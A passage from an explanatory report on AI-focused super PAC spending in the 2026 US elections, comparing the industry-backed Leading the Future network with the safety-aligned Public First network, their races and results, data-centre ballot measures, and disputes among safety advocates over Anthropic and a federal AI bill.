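| Main backers | investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spent | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

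By these figures, the pro-safety network outspent the industry network. The writer Molly White's tracker gives a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, but it counts only spending on House and Senate races, and the networks also spent elsewhere.

Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may restrict less than it appears to, because funding a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. The Stanford Review describes Anthropic as the non-profit's primary funder.

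The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

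Both networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate therefore mostly reflects its choice of safe seats. Its largest risk was the $4.8 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

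Public First helped elect Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules the group's donors oppose.

### What the results mean

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects that members of Congress will now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

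The results are weaker evidence than that, because the Democrats won easily almost everywhere. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost, so many of Leading the Future's defeats may have had little to do with AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor. But according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

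Data centres were the clearest issue. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that successful Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about them. But people may vote against a data centre because they are worried about electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence that the movement's warnings of extinction had persuaded anyone.

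Leading the Future can also succeed without winning arguments. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, and access to a few dozen grateful members helps a group do it.

### Disagreement among allies

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures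 within a week.

Erickson had raised the same question, and Coxon had made the same accusation when he resigned. The usual defence, given in the July statement that Amodei signed, is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals who don't. This is a serious argument, but any competitor could use it, however careless. The dispute is also evidence against a single coordinated movement, since Sacks's network would contain both Anthropic and many of the people denouncing it.

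Allies disagree about tactics as well. Leicht describes how prominent safety groups rejected a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The bill would create a national version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI and, in return, override many other state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

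Leicht, who says he liked the bill, thinks the groups made a reasonable bet that waiting would bring a better deal. But he also thinks a politician with new ideas about AI safety will now expect an attack from the people who should be most interested in those ideas. So far the bet looks better than it did when he wrote. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress, although it would still need Trump's signature.
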